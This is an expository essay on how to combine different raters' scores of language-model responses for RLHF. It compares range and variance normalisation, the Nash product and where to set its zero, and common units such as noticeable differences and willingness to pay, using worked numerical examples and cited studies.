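B wins by 1.80 to 1.75 when scores are divided by each rater's range, but A wins by 4.55 to 4.50 when they are divided by the standard deviation. Dee's other five scores lie within 20 points of each other, and the single 0 for F makes Dee's range five times as wide. Dividing by the range therefore reduces Dee's preference for A over B to a fifth of a unit, which is less than Eli's preference for B. That one score has less effect on Dee's other preferences when the divisor is the standard deviation.

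Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find the range unfair for this reason, and give the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism. On this theory, the best possible world contains ten billion happy lives and the worst contains ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it sorts almost everything into two classes. A rater who gives every response either 0 or 100 similarly gains influence over one who saves the extremes for rare cases.

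They also offer two mathematical arguments. For the first, treat a person's utilities for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The points with all coordinates equal form a line, and a person on that line is indifferent between everything and has no influence on the outcome. We can therefore measure people's say by their distance from the line. The closest point on the line has the person's mean utility as each of its coordinates, so the distance is

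√[(u₁ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²],

where m is the mean. This is the standard deviation times √n, so giving everyone equal say means giving them equal standard deviations. But the result depends on how we measure distance. If only the largest gap between coordinates counts, the same argument supports the range. Adding up the gaps instead supports dividing by the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer ordinary distance, which treats all directions alike, but they don't think that this argument is enough to settle the matter.

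Their second argument is about voting power, meaning how much a person gains on average if we increase their weight very slightly. Suppose two options differ in utility for the person by d. The chance that the extra weight tips the decision between them is proportional to d, and the person gains d if it does, so the expected gain is proportional to d². Averaged over all pairs of options, d² is proportional to the variance. If we ignored the size of the gain and equalised only the chance of tipping a decision, we would use the average of d instead, which is another measure of spread. They think it is more natural to include the gain, so they tentatively favour variance.

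A collaborator on this research is less satisfied. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* says that the search for a principled normalisation failed in a certain sense. The disagreement with Dhillon and Mertens also remains. If developers add an exact copy of response F, neither range changes but both standard deviations do, which weak independence forbids. A supporter of variance normalisation has to say which options to include and how much each should count. Developers make that choice, knowingly or not, when they sample responses for rating.

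Neither method stops raters from misrepresenting their preferences. According to the same post, every normalisation that always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome can be manipulated by lying unless one person dictates the result. Under the range-normalised sum, Cam can't make C win but can prevent A from winning. If Cam scores B at 100 instead of 60, B's total rises from 1.8 to 2.2 and overtakes A's 2. Under variance normalisation, the lie reduces Cam's weight by spreading out Cam's scores, but B still beats A by 5.04 to 4.87.

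### When one person has much more at stake

The main objection to any normalisation is that it treats someone who hardly cares like someone for whom everything depends on the decision. This is starkest with two options, because each person gives 1 to the better option and 0 to the worse, so adding up the normalised scores is the same as counting votes. A developer who normalised separately for each pair of responses would therefore get the same circular rankings that majority voting produces. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that all methods of this kind, which they call narrow, can give circular recommendations.

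Putting every rater on the same range can go badly wrong, as an example with five kindergarten children shows. In outcome x, four children gain a toy each and the fifth dies. Normalising over x and the alternative, y, gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1. Peitler and Schlag use the example in their case against independence, but independence isn't the problem here, because there is no third option for it to exclude. The example comes from Pearce (2021), who uses it in *Individual and Social Welfare* against Arrow's claim that rankings contain everything relevant about people's tastes. In a second version, we learn nothing new about the outcomes themselves. A messenger reports only that four of the children said they supposed x would be better and asked to go back to playing, while the fifth said x would plunge her into a crisis she would probably never escape. The children rank the outcomes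 as before, and Pearce again leans towards y.

The usual reply is that two options are too few to show how much each child stands to gain or lose, so Peitler and Schlag added outcomes where one healthy child dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. Suppose each healthy child would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of dying to get one more toy. On a scale from 0 for that child's own death to 1 for 1,001 toys, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0.999999. The fifth child's utility is 0 under x and close to 1 under y, so y now wins with a total of almost 5 against 4 for x. In Pearce's second version, the four children's lack of interest would show up in the same way once we asked them about things they do care about.

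The added outcomes affect Gonczarowski and Segev's measure only if they are on the Pareto frontier. Suppose that when a healthy child dies, the other children get only what they would have had under y. These outcomes are no better than y for anyone and much worse for one child, so they are not on the frontier. The ordinary range still includes them, and y still wins. Gonczarowski and Segev's measure leaves them out, so each healthy child's range shrinks to the value of a single toy, and x becomes the efficient choice. Excluding such outcomes keeps them from distorting the weights, but here they were the only evidence that the toys didn't matter much.

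Ratings of model responses raise the same problem. Over A, B and C, the range-normalised sum picks A. Now suppose we measure each rater's range over a much wider set of responses, in which Ann, Ben and Cam would each score some responses 0 and others 100. Everyone's range becomes 100, so the normalised scores are the raw scores divided by 100, and C wins. Someone who adds raw scores could therefore claim to be normalising too, over every response a model could conceivably write. That claim depends on all three raters using the ends of the slider for their own best and worst conceivable responses.

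Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to normalise over all the decisions that might come up, because this lets a single decision matter more to some people than to others. They concede that this is much harder in practice. It requires knowing roughly where a response falls among all possible responses, which people often don't know. They accept the difficulty because they are asking which decision is right, and they leave open what procedure people should follow. A developer with a fixed budget for ratings can't set the difficulty aside so easily.

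Even the widest set of outcomes can't show that one person's whole range is smaller than another's. Pearce thinks it possible, but unlikely, that the fifth child is so depressed that she scarcely prefers life to death. If nothing else matters much to her either, normalisation scales up her weak preferences until they count as much as anyone's. Someone who normalises for fairness can accept this, since it gives the child the same say as the others. But anyone who believes that people's best and worst outcomes really are equally far apart has to deny that such a child could exist.

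## The view that utilities should be multiplied

Range normalisation fixes two points on each person's scale, the worst response and the best. Multiplication needs only one, a zero from which to measure the person's gains. Once the zeros are set, the units don't affect the ranking. Multiplying all of Cam's gains by a positive number k multiplies every product by k, because Cam's gain is a factor in each.

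We can check this on the three raters, taking each person's worst response as their zero. In raw points, B gives Ann a gain of 12, Ben 6 and Cam 60, for a product of 12 × 6 × 60 = 4,320. On the 0-to-1 scale, the product was 0.216. The raw product is 20 × 10 × 100 times larger, which is the product of the three raters' ranges. The same factor applies to every response, so B wins on either scale.

The rule still compares people. Doubling one person's gain makes up for halving another's, whatever the units, so equal percentage changes count equally.

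### Nash's bargaining solution

The rule comes from the theory of negotiation. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) asks what two people should expect to gain from a deal if both are fully rational, equally skilled at bargaining and aware of each other's tastes. Nash set both people's utilities to zero if they make no deal, and left the units of each person's utility arbitrary. Any lottery between two possible deals also counts as a possible deal. The solution must meet four conditions, the last of which is part of Nash's set-up.

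| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | No other possible deal is better for both people. |
| Symmetry | If, in some choice of units, swapping the two people leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, they gain equally in those units. |
| Contraction | If some deals become unavailable but the solution isn't one of them, it remains the solution. |
| Scale invariance | Changing either person's unit doesn't change the solution. |

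Only one rule meets all four: choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

The proof is short. Choose the units so that the deal with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No possible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, with gains x and y, where x + y = 2 + e. A lottery with a small chance t of this deal, and the original deal otherwise, would have the product

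(1 + t(x − 1))(1 + t(y − 1)) = 1 + te + t²(x − 1)(y − 1).

When t is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product exceeds 1, which contradicts our assumption that 1 was the largest product. So all the possible deals lie on or below the line x + y = 2, and we can draw a large square around them with one side on that line. If every point in the square were a possible deal, symmetry and efficiency would make (1, 1) the solution. Removing the extra points leaves (1, 1) available, so by contraction it is also the solution to the original problem.

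Nash illustrates the result with a barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product is largest when Bill trades everything except the box for everything Jack owns except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by 10 would not change which trade has the largest product, but the largest sum would then come from giving Jack everything Bill owns.

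Most critics of the solution have attacked contraction. (Writers on bargaining usually call it "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but Arrow's condition of that name is about changes in people's preferences, not in the set of options.) Suppose the deals that disappear were all good for the same person. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes William Thomson's question: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution that gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained. For Ann, Ben and Cam, it picks B, which gets each of them 60% of the way to their favourite.

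### From a bargain to a collective ranking

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the idea from a negotiation between two people to ranking options for a whole society, which is closer to the situation of a developer with thousands of raters. They replaced the outcome of a failed negotiation with a fixed "origin", an option that is among the worst for everybody but doesn't have to be what would happen if people failed to agree. From several conditions on the collective ranking, they derived the rule that ranks options by the product of people's gains over this origin.

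In Sen's theory, no rule is acceptable if the zero and unit of every person's utility scale are both arbitrary. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, covers the cases where only one of them is arbitrary. He considers rules that treat everyone alike, respect unanimous preferences, ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect and never count a reduction in inequality as a loss. Under mild technical assumptions, the sum is the only such rule that doesn't depend on anyone's zero, and the product is the only one that doesn't depend on anyone's unit. The product also favors more equal utilities when the sum is the same. For example, 4 and 4 have the same sum as 2 and 6, but their product is 16 rather than 12.

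The two-person case shows why. Suppose a rule treats both people alike, ignores the units of their utilities, and ranks (4, 1) above (2, 2). Halving the first person's numbers and doubling the second's in both outcomes changes only the units, so the rule must also rank (2, 2) above (1, 4). But (1, 4) is (4, 1) with the people swapped, so the rule must rank (2, 2) above (4, 1), which is a contradiction. Ranking (4, 1) below (2, 2) fails in the same way, so the two outcomes, which have the same product, must tie. By the same argument, any pair (a, b) ties with (√ab, √ab), so only the product matters.

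If the rule may treat people differently, the result is a weighted product,

u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ,

in which an exponent of 2 counts a person twice. Nakada and Nakamura derive it by taking logarithms, which requires all the utilities to be positive. Multiplying Cam's utilities by k adds log k to each of their logarithms. A ranking that ignores units therefore can't depend on where anyone's logarithms start, only on how much they change between one outcome and another. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti then implies that y ranks above x exactly when

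w₁(log y₁ − log x₁) + … + wₙ(log yₙ − log xₙ)

is positive, which is the weighted product in logarithmic form. As in Harsanyi's theorem, nothing in the argument determines the weights until we require equal treatment. Unlike Harsanyi's weights, though, these have a meaning without a choice of units, because rescaling Cam's utilities doesn't change what an exponent of 2 does.

### Policies that mix responses

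A language model doesn't have to give the same response every time. Its policy assigns a probability to each response, much as a lottery does to each deal in Nash's theory. Suppose the model gives A with probability p and B otherwise. On the 0-to-1 scale, Ann and Ben then each expect 0.6 + 0.4p and Cam expects 0.6 − 0.6p, so the product is

(0.6 + 0.4p)² × (0.6 − 0.6p).

With p = 0, the product is 0.216, the same as for B. With p = 1/6, it rises to 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.5 = 0.222, because Ann and Ben each gain 11% compared with always getting B, which slightly outweighs Cam's 17% loss.

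To find the best p, we can maximise the logarithm of the product, which peaks in the same place. Its slope is zero when

0.8/(0.6 + 0.4p) = 0.6/(0.6 − 0.6p).

Cross-multiplying gives 0.48 − 0.48p = 0.36 + 0.24p, so p = 1/6. Including C doesn't help. Shifting a little probability towards a response raises the logarithm of the product only if that response's utilities, each divided by that rater's current expected utility, add up to more than 3, the number of raters. At p = 1/6, the totals are 3 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Because the logarithm is concave, a policy that no small shift can improve is the best one overall.

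The best mixture also depends on the weights. If Cam's exponent were 0.5 instead of 1, the best policy would give A half the time. Nakada and Nakamura describe a more cautious family of rules for people who can't settle on one set of weights. In one version, a change counts as an improvement only if every weighting under consideration favours it. A developer who was unsure whether Cam's exponent should be 0.5 or 1 would have no grounds for choosing among the policies that give A between a sixth and a half of the time.

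All this assumes that we average each person's utility first and multiply afterwards. If we multiply first, the mixture gets 5/6 of B's 0.216 and 1/6 of A's 0, which makes 0.18, so it is worse than always choosing B. Standard RLHF maximises the average reward, so if a developer made the reward equal to the product of the raters' utilities, the multiplication would come first, and training would produce the one-in-six policy only by accident.

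### Whether a group may prefer a mixture

Preferring a mixture to each of its parts violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which says that mixing the same third outcome into two options must not change the preference between them. The product ranks B above A. If we mix one part of each option with five parts of B, B stays the same and A becomes the one-in-six policy. The condition therefore requires B to rank above that policy, but the product ranks B below it. The rule's collective preferences don't fit expected utility, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it.

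Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, accepts randomising between outcomes for the sake of fairness. The example below, which uses invented utilities, illustrates the defence with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |

If Alice and Bob had to pick Atlanta or Boston without tossing a coin, they would pick Boston, because the product of their utilities is 3 for Boston and 2 for Atlanta. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, where they would both move, and they are choosing where to live if he doesn't get it. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 1.2 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of 9.84. With Boston, Alice's is 1 and Bob's is 8.6, for a product of 8.6. So they choose Atlanta, although the chance of California is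 the same either way. Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants most, so it seems fair that Alice should get the city she prefers if he doesn't get the job.

The standard objection is that someone could make money from the couple. Once they hear that Bob didn't get the job, only Atlanta and Boston are left, and they should be willing to pay a penny to switch to Boston. The defender answers that the couple would refuse, because they are carrying out a plan that was fair when they made it. Critics reply that Bob is no happier in Atlanta for having had a chance of California. They add that the couple could move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice, which might suit both of them better. But Bob needs something to compensate her with, and raters of model responses don't usually pay each other.

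Another reply is that the case doesn't require giving up expected utility. If "Boston after Bob has had his chance" counts as a different outcome from plain "Boston", the couple can value the two differently and still meet all the conditions. This is formally consistent, but it allows almost any behaviour to count as expected-utility maximisation, so it hardly refutes the defender. Some critics would rather say that the couple has adopted a fair procedure and has no collective preferences, but a developer can accept that description and still use the rule.

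In training, maximising the product of utilities separately for each prompt can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the model can answer one prompt in a way that gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, or in a way that gives them 4 each. On a second prompt, the choice is between 1 and 9, or 4 each. The product favours the even answer on both prompts, by 16 to 9. But if each person got their favourite answer once, both would average 5 instead of 4. Multiplying people's averages over all prompts avoids this, but the right answer to one prompt then depends on how people fared on the others.

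### Units on which the sum and the minimum agree

Garrabrant also argues for the product on the grounds that we don't know how to choose units of utility. Adding utilities requires weights and units, and maximin requires zeros and units, but the product requires only weights and zeros. Those seem easier to settle than units, on which Garrabrant admits to having "nothing". Badly chosen units produce absurd results under the other two rules. The sum would give nearly everything to a Cookie Monster who gets a bazillion units of utility from each cookie, and maximin would devote nearly everything to an Oscar the Grouch whose utility never rises above a bazillionth.

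Given the weights and zeros, there are units for which both rules recommend the policy with the largest product. In the three-rater example, we can find them by dividing each person's utilities by what they expect from the one-in-six policy, which is 2/3 for Ann and Ben and 1/2 for Cam. Everyone then expects 1 from that policy, so its total is 3. A, B and C have totals of 3, 3 and 2, so no policy can have a total above 3. No policy can give all three raters more than 1 either, because its total would then be above 3. The same rescaling doesn't work for B. Dividing everyone's utilities by 0.6 gives each of them 1 from B, but A's total becomes 3.33, which is higher than B's total of 3.

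After a reader questioned the proof, Garrabrant clarified that the units are unique only if everyone must end up with the same utility. A more serious weakness is that we found the units by working backwards from the answer. They make Cam's range a third larger than Ann's, and nothing we know about Cam's feelings supports that. The argument does show that someone who adds utilities and someone who protects the worst-off could agree on this policy, as long as neither has firm views about units.

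### Where to put the zero

Multiplying utilities makes their units irrelevant, but the result then depends heavily on where each person's zero is set. If we add 2 to every utility on the 0-to-1 scale, as if each person's zero lay two full ranges below their worst response, A now scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 and beats B, which scores 2.6 × 2.6 × 2.6 = 17.58. The winner switches when the added constant exceeds about 1.26, even though adding it doesn't change anyone's preferences among the responses or among gambles on them.

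Moving from B to A used to reduce Cam's utility by 100% and now reduces it by 23%, from 2.6 to 2. As the zeros are set lower, these percentages shrink, and ranking responses by the product approaches ranking them by a weighted sum. If a person's zero is a large distance K below their worst response, the logarithm of K + u is close to log K + u/K, so the person's utilities have a weight of 1/K in the total. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with the smallest weights given to the people whose zeros are furthest below their worst responses.

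If only Cam's zero moves, by the same two ranges, A wins by 2 to 0.94. This makes sense in a negotiation, where someone with a dreadful alternative has to accept a worse deal rather than walk away. But a dreadful alternative is a strange reason for a model to reflect a person's preferences less. Raters would also have a motive to exaggerate how acceptable their alternative is.

A developer could set the zero at each rater's least preferred response, the existing model or no answer. The table shows how much this choice matters for Ann, Ben and Cam. The last row assumes that the existing model gives A, B and C equally often, and excludes any policy that leaves someone worse off than under that model.

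| Zero point | Best single response | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's worst response | B | A 1 time in 6, otherwise B |
| Two ranges below each rater's worst response | A | A 13 times in 18, otherwise B |
| What each rater expects from the existing model | B | A 1 time in 54, otherwise B |

The easiest zero point to find is each rater's worst response, since the ratings already contain it. Yves Sprumont derived the product rule with this zero from a condition on adding options that nobody finds worse than their previous worst. But any response that is somebody's worst gets a product of zero. With four responses and a thousand raters, each response will probably be somebody's worst, so the rule can't rank them. It can still rank policies that mix the responses, because a policy that sometimes gives each response leaves every rater's utility above zero.

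Setting zero at the reference model, the one that RLHF training starts from, is closer to what Nash had in mind, because the developer can keep that model if people can't agree on a change. Developers would have to rule out responses that make anyone worse off than the reference, both for fairness and because two losses multiply to a positive number. In the last row of the table, C's gains are −0.533, −0.533 and 0.467, so its product is 0.133, hundreds of times larger than B's. This zero also protects whoever the reference model already favours. If that model always gives A, Ann and Ben have nothing to gain, so no policy can improve matters for all three.

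Developers could set the zero at no answer by showing raters a refusal and asking them to score it like any other response. Everyone would then be scoring the same outcome. However, Nakamura and Kaneko require the zero to be among the worst options for everybody, and some raters think silence is better than a harmful answer. A rater who thinks the model should refuse a particular request has a negative gain from every answer. If the rule may not leave anyone below zero, that one rater can make the model refuse.

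Garrabrant suggests choosing a default world such that some outcome would leave everyone at least as well off. This excludes some candidates but doesn't determine which of the rest to use. Ratings of the available responses can't determine that either, because the choice depends on what people are entitled to if there is no agreement. Of the three candidates, the reference model seems the most defensible when a developer is revising a system that most people already find acceptable, and the least defensible when the developer is trying to correct a bias in that system.

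### What people choose when sums and products disagree

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) examines which rule people find fair. US adults imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and they picked "the best compromise". Each proposal benefited three equally large groups to varying degrees, with benefits such as cheaper visits, shorter waits or longer lives. In one scenario, a proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

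The two rules seldom disagree in such simple cases. When benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101, they disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. The researchers presented 18 of these in four contexts and collected three answers to each version, or 216 for each way of displaying the numbers. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 answers (54%) matched the product, 37 (17%) matched the sum, and the rest were for the third proposal. Some participants also saw bar charts whose areas represented the sums, boxes whose volumes represented the products, or both. Between 67% and 76% of answers in these groups matched the product, and even the bar charts didn't move people towards the sum.

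The researchers also tested scenarios in which the two rules agreed. Without charts, only 42% of answers matched what both rules recommended, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so many participants evidently struggled with the raw figures. With charts, at least 64% did. Participants also favoured the product over maximin, and over sums with a penalty for inequality wherever the two disagreed.

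This is good evidence that people dislike adding up benefits when one group gets almost nothing. It is little evidence about incomparable utilities, because a dollar or a day was the same unit for every group, whereas Cam's scale might differ from Ann's. The participants' answers also fit a sum of utilities, if they thought that each extra dollar matters less the more a group has already saved. Moore and colleagues also did not vary the zero. If the same two proposals saved every group an extra $100, the uneven one would also have the larger product, by 4.1 million to 3.4 million, but the experiment did not test whether people would then switch to it.

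Moore and colleagues found such disagreements in 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that weighs the values for and against an action, and in about 1% of cases from two other datasets. They warn that these are rough estimates, since the rate depends heavily on the form of the numbers.

### Products in RLHF theory

Some theorists of RLHF have built the product into training. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, consider several groups of raters, which they call parties, whose preferences conflict. In their opening example, half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. If a developer pools everyone's pairwise choices, each comparison comes out even and a single reward model can't tell the responses apart. Adding the two rewards doesn't help, because every response totals 1. The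 products are 0, 0.25 and 0, which singles out B. (A policy that tosses a coin between A and C also gives each half 0.5 on average, so once mixtures are allowed it ties with B.)

Zhong and colleagues' method records which party made each choice and estimates a separate reward function for each party. It assumes that these functions depend on a few shared features, so data from one party can improve the estimates for another. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method finds a range of plausible rewards for each party and picks the policy with the best worst-case result over that range. The result can be measured by the sum, the product or the minimum across parties. Zhong and colleagues prove limits on how far the resulting policy can fall short, provided that the data cover the relevant responses well enough. They take the parties and their weights as given and assume that the parties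 answer honestly, but acknowledge later work showing that parties can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

Pairwise choices can't determine the zero point of a party's rewards, so the theorist has to choose it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding 2 to all of a party's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states that the bargaining version of the rule subtracts each party's lowest reward before multiplying.

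Park and colleagues chose a family of rules with the opposite strengths. They combine the rewards r₁ to rₙ of n raters into

(1/α) × log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αrₙ))/n].

This approaches the average as α approaches zero, the lowest reward as α becomes very negative, and the highest as α becomes very large. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards never changes the winner, but changing everyone's units can. With α = −1 and the 0-to-1 scores of Ann, Ben and Cam, B beats A by 0.60 to 0.55. If we divide all the scores by ten, A beats B by 0.066 to 0.060. A developer who uses this family doesn't need a meaningful zero, but does need a common unit to give α a meaning.

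Despite the shared name, "Nash learning from human feedback" treats training as a game between two policies and doesn't multiply anyone's utilities.

Subtracting each party's lowest reward also requires choosing which responses to compare. In a small batch, a party's lowest-rated response may be a decent answer, but the rule will strongly avoid it because it gives that party a utility of zero. If the comparison includes every text the model could write, the lowest reward belongs to gibberish or abuse, far below any response the developer is seriously considering. The product then behaves like a weighted sum in which each party's weight depends on how much it hates responses that nobody would choose.

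## The view that a common unit can be found

Robbins thought that no observation could show whether Cam cares more than Ann. Some researchers treat this as a measurement problem that might be solvable. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that we seem to lack an "outside thing" against which two people could both measure their utilities. If we had one, as we have the metre for length, we could express everyone's gains and losses in it and add them up. Proposed units include the smallest difference a person can notice, money, and the time a person takes to decide.

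### What a common unit is

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, by Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines, defines the idea precisely. In its simplest example, people have preferences over bundles of two goods, and each person's utility has the form

u(x, y) = x + v(y),

where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. The function v can differ from person to person, so people may disagree sharply about the second good. But if we add t units of the first good to any bundle, everyone's utility rises by exactly t. A utility difference of 5 then means the same thing for everybody, namely the value of five more units of the first good. Economists call such utilities quasilinear.

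The unit doesn't have to be a physical good. Caradonna and Raines allow any family of changes φₜ that turn one situation into another, as long as a change of size zero does nothing and two changes in a row have the same effect as one change of their combined size. The family is a common unit if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

holds for every person's utility function u, every situation x and every feasible t. We can describe the changes without mentioning anyone's preferences, which is what makes them an outside thing. Once we choose a family that works, it determines each person's utility function except for the zero.

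For groups that have a common unit, the sum is the only rule left under conditions like Arrow's, as earlier theorems also showed. Those theorems assumed that units were comparable. The definition of a common unit shows when that assumption is consistent, and it can fail. Each change in the family has to make everyone better off, so a group has no common unit if every possible change harms somebody. Ann and Cam would have no common unit if A and C were the only responses, because any shift of probability between those responses would harm one of them.

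### Three units for the same three raters

With B available, Ann, Ben and Cam do have a common unit. Each of them prefers B to a coin toss between A and C, so moving probability from A and C to B can benefit all three. Suppose we move 10 percentage points from A and 10 from C to B. On the 0-to-1 scale, Ann's expected utility rises by −0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.02, and so do Ben's and Cam's. If we call this change one unit, everyone's range is 50 units. Adding utilities in this unit gives the same ranking as the range-normalised sum, and A wins.

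Other shifts of probability towards B also benefit all three raters, and they give different results.

| Points taken from A | Points taken from C | Ann's and Ben's ranges, in units | Cam's range, in units | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | A |
| 10 | 12 | 31 | 83 | B |
| 8 | 10 | 36 | 125 | C |

Cam likes C best, so a shift that takes more from C than from A is worth less to Cam, and more of these shifts fit into Cam's range. All three rows satisfy the definition of a common unit.

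Caradonna and Raines prove that, for preferences over lotteries, shifting fixed amounts of probability produces a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, with weights that depend on the shift. If everyone agrees on the worst and best outcomes, shifting probability from one to the other produces the range-normalised sum.

The Nash product comes from using a proportional change as the common unit. Suppose everyone likes gibberish least and we give it a utility of zero. If we raise the probability of every other response by 10% and lower the probability of gibberish to compensate, everyone's expected utility rises by 10%. The logarithms of their expected utilities therefore all rise by the same amount, and ranking lotteries by the sum of these logarithms is the same as ranking them by the product of the expected utilities. When people's preferences are varied enough, the only other common units combine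 a fixed shift with a proportional one.

On this account, supporters of the three rules all add utilities and disagree only about the unit. The result also shows that some rules, such as adding the square roots of people's expected utilities, can't be justified this way, because no unit fits them. But it doesn't tell a developer which row of the table to use. When several units fit, Caradonna and Raines write, choosing between them takes "additional economic or normative considerations". They also don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel. One unit might please Ann greatly and Cam hardly at all, and treating the two gains as equal would still be consistent. So anyone who proposes a particular unit has to explain why equal amounts of it should count equally.

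### The smallest noticeable difference

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Psychologists use the term "just-noticeable difference" for the smallest change a person can reliably detect. In experiments with weights, for example, it is usually the difference at which people pick out the heavier object 75% of the time. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) turns Edgeworth's proposal into a theorem.

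They build on an example of Luce's about coffee. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup with no sugar and a cup with one grain, or between one grain and two, and so on. If indifference always carried over from one pair to the next, people wouldn't care how much sugar was in their coffee. Luce therefore assumed that a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is that person's threshold. The threshold gives utility a unit that ordinary choices can reveal, without any gambles. We could count how many noticeable steps lie between C and A for Ann, and do the same for Cam.

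Argenziano and Gilboa then impose one condition, which they call Consistency. If a change affects only one person, society should prefer it if and only if that person noticeably prefers it. Society has a threshold too, and it ignores any change that the only person affected can't detect.

This condition implies both the adding and the weights. If Ann's utility rises by exactly one of her thresholds, society's utility must rise by exactly one of its own, whatever anyone else has. If Ann goes up three steps and Ben then goes down two, society goes up one. Counting steps in this way gives

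U = (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ + constant,

where δ₀ is society's threshold and δ₁ to δₙ are the individuals' thresholds. Each person's weight is thus proportional to the inverse of their threshold. The formula applies to situations that lie a whole number of steps apart for everyone. In between, the theorem guarantees only that society's utility rises when an individual's does.

Yew-Kwang Ng had derived the same weights in 1975 from a different condition, that society should prefer x if at least half the people noticeably prefer x and nobody noticeably prefers the alternative. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this condition would justify taking a cent from someone who won't notice and giving it to someone who will. Consistency avoids the problem because it applies only when everybody else's situation stays exactly the same.

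Counting noticeable steps often agrees with common judgements about need. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between the car and the door, while a healthy driver may not. A dollar makes an obvious difference to someone who is starving and hardly any to someone who spends $500 a day.

But people who discriminate more finely don't always have more at stake. Argenziano and Gilboa consider two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, to be divided between a connoisseur and a novice who can barely tell them apart. Their rule gives the better bottle to the connoisseur, which they admit can seem outrageous. They reply that the novice could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, so over several periods the rule may give the novice some of the good wine now so that both people can enjoy it later. A novice who is unable to learn would still always get the ordinary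 wine.

Similarly, an editor might distinguish thirty grades of quality between two explanations of how to take a medicine. A patient about to take it might distinguish only three, from dangerous to clear, and have far more at stake. The rule would give the editor ten times as much influence over the choice.

The 75% detection rate is a convention, and a developer who used 60% would get the same relative weights only if everyone's threshold shrank by the same proportion. The theorem also assumes that each person consumes their own goods, so that a change can affect one person alone. But a single model gives everyone the same response, so a developer would have to imagine changing it for only one rater.

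### Money

An easier method is to ask people what they would pay. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this method for model responses, although its main concern is how to weigh prompts against each other. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the wording on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but most people would rather have the first.

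A training method that sees only which response won each comparison provably cannot always find the best model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, with the first model better on the first prompt and the second model better on the second. A developer who cares more about the first prompt will prefer the first model, and one who cares more about the second prompt will prefer the second. Yet both developers would choose the same response in every comparison. A method trained on those choices gets identical data from both, so it picks the same model for both, which is the worse model for one of them.

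Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, who judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from existing datasets. For each pair, they stated the most they would be happy to pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. This took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. The amounts were hypothetical. For part of the data, the labellers compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money.

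Their training method fits a reward function r by making the sum of

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

as small as possible, where w is the stated amount for getting response y′ instead of y. A $5 preference therefore calls for five times as large a gap in reward as a $1 preference. Whitfill and Slocum mostly tested a version that adjusts the language model directly, and compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that does the same with choices alone.

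On pairs held out from both models' training, the model trained on amounts predicted the stated amounts with 55.92% lower squared error than the DPO model. This shows that the amounts weren't just noise, but the new method was expected to do better because the DPO model was trained without them.

A smaller experiment is a better test. Labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for them to say which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, the method that used amounts favoured the right model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, it favoured the right model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for DPO.

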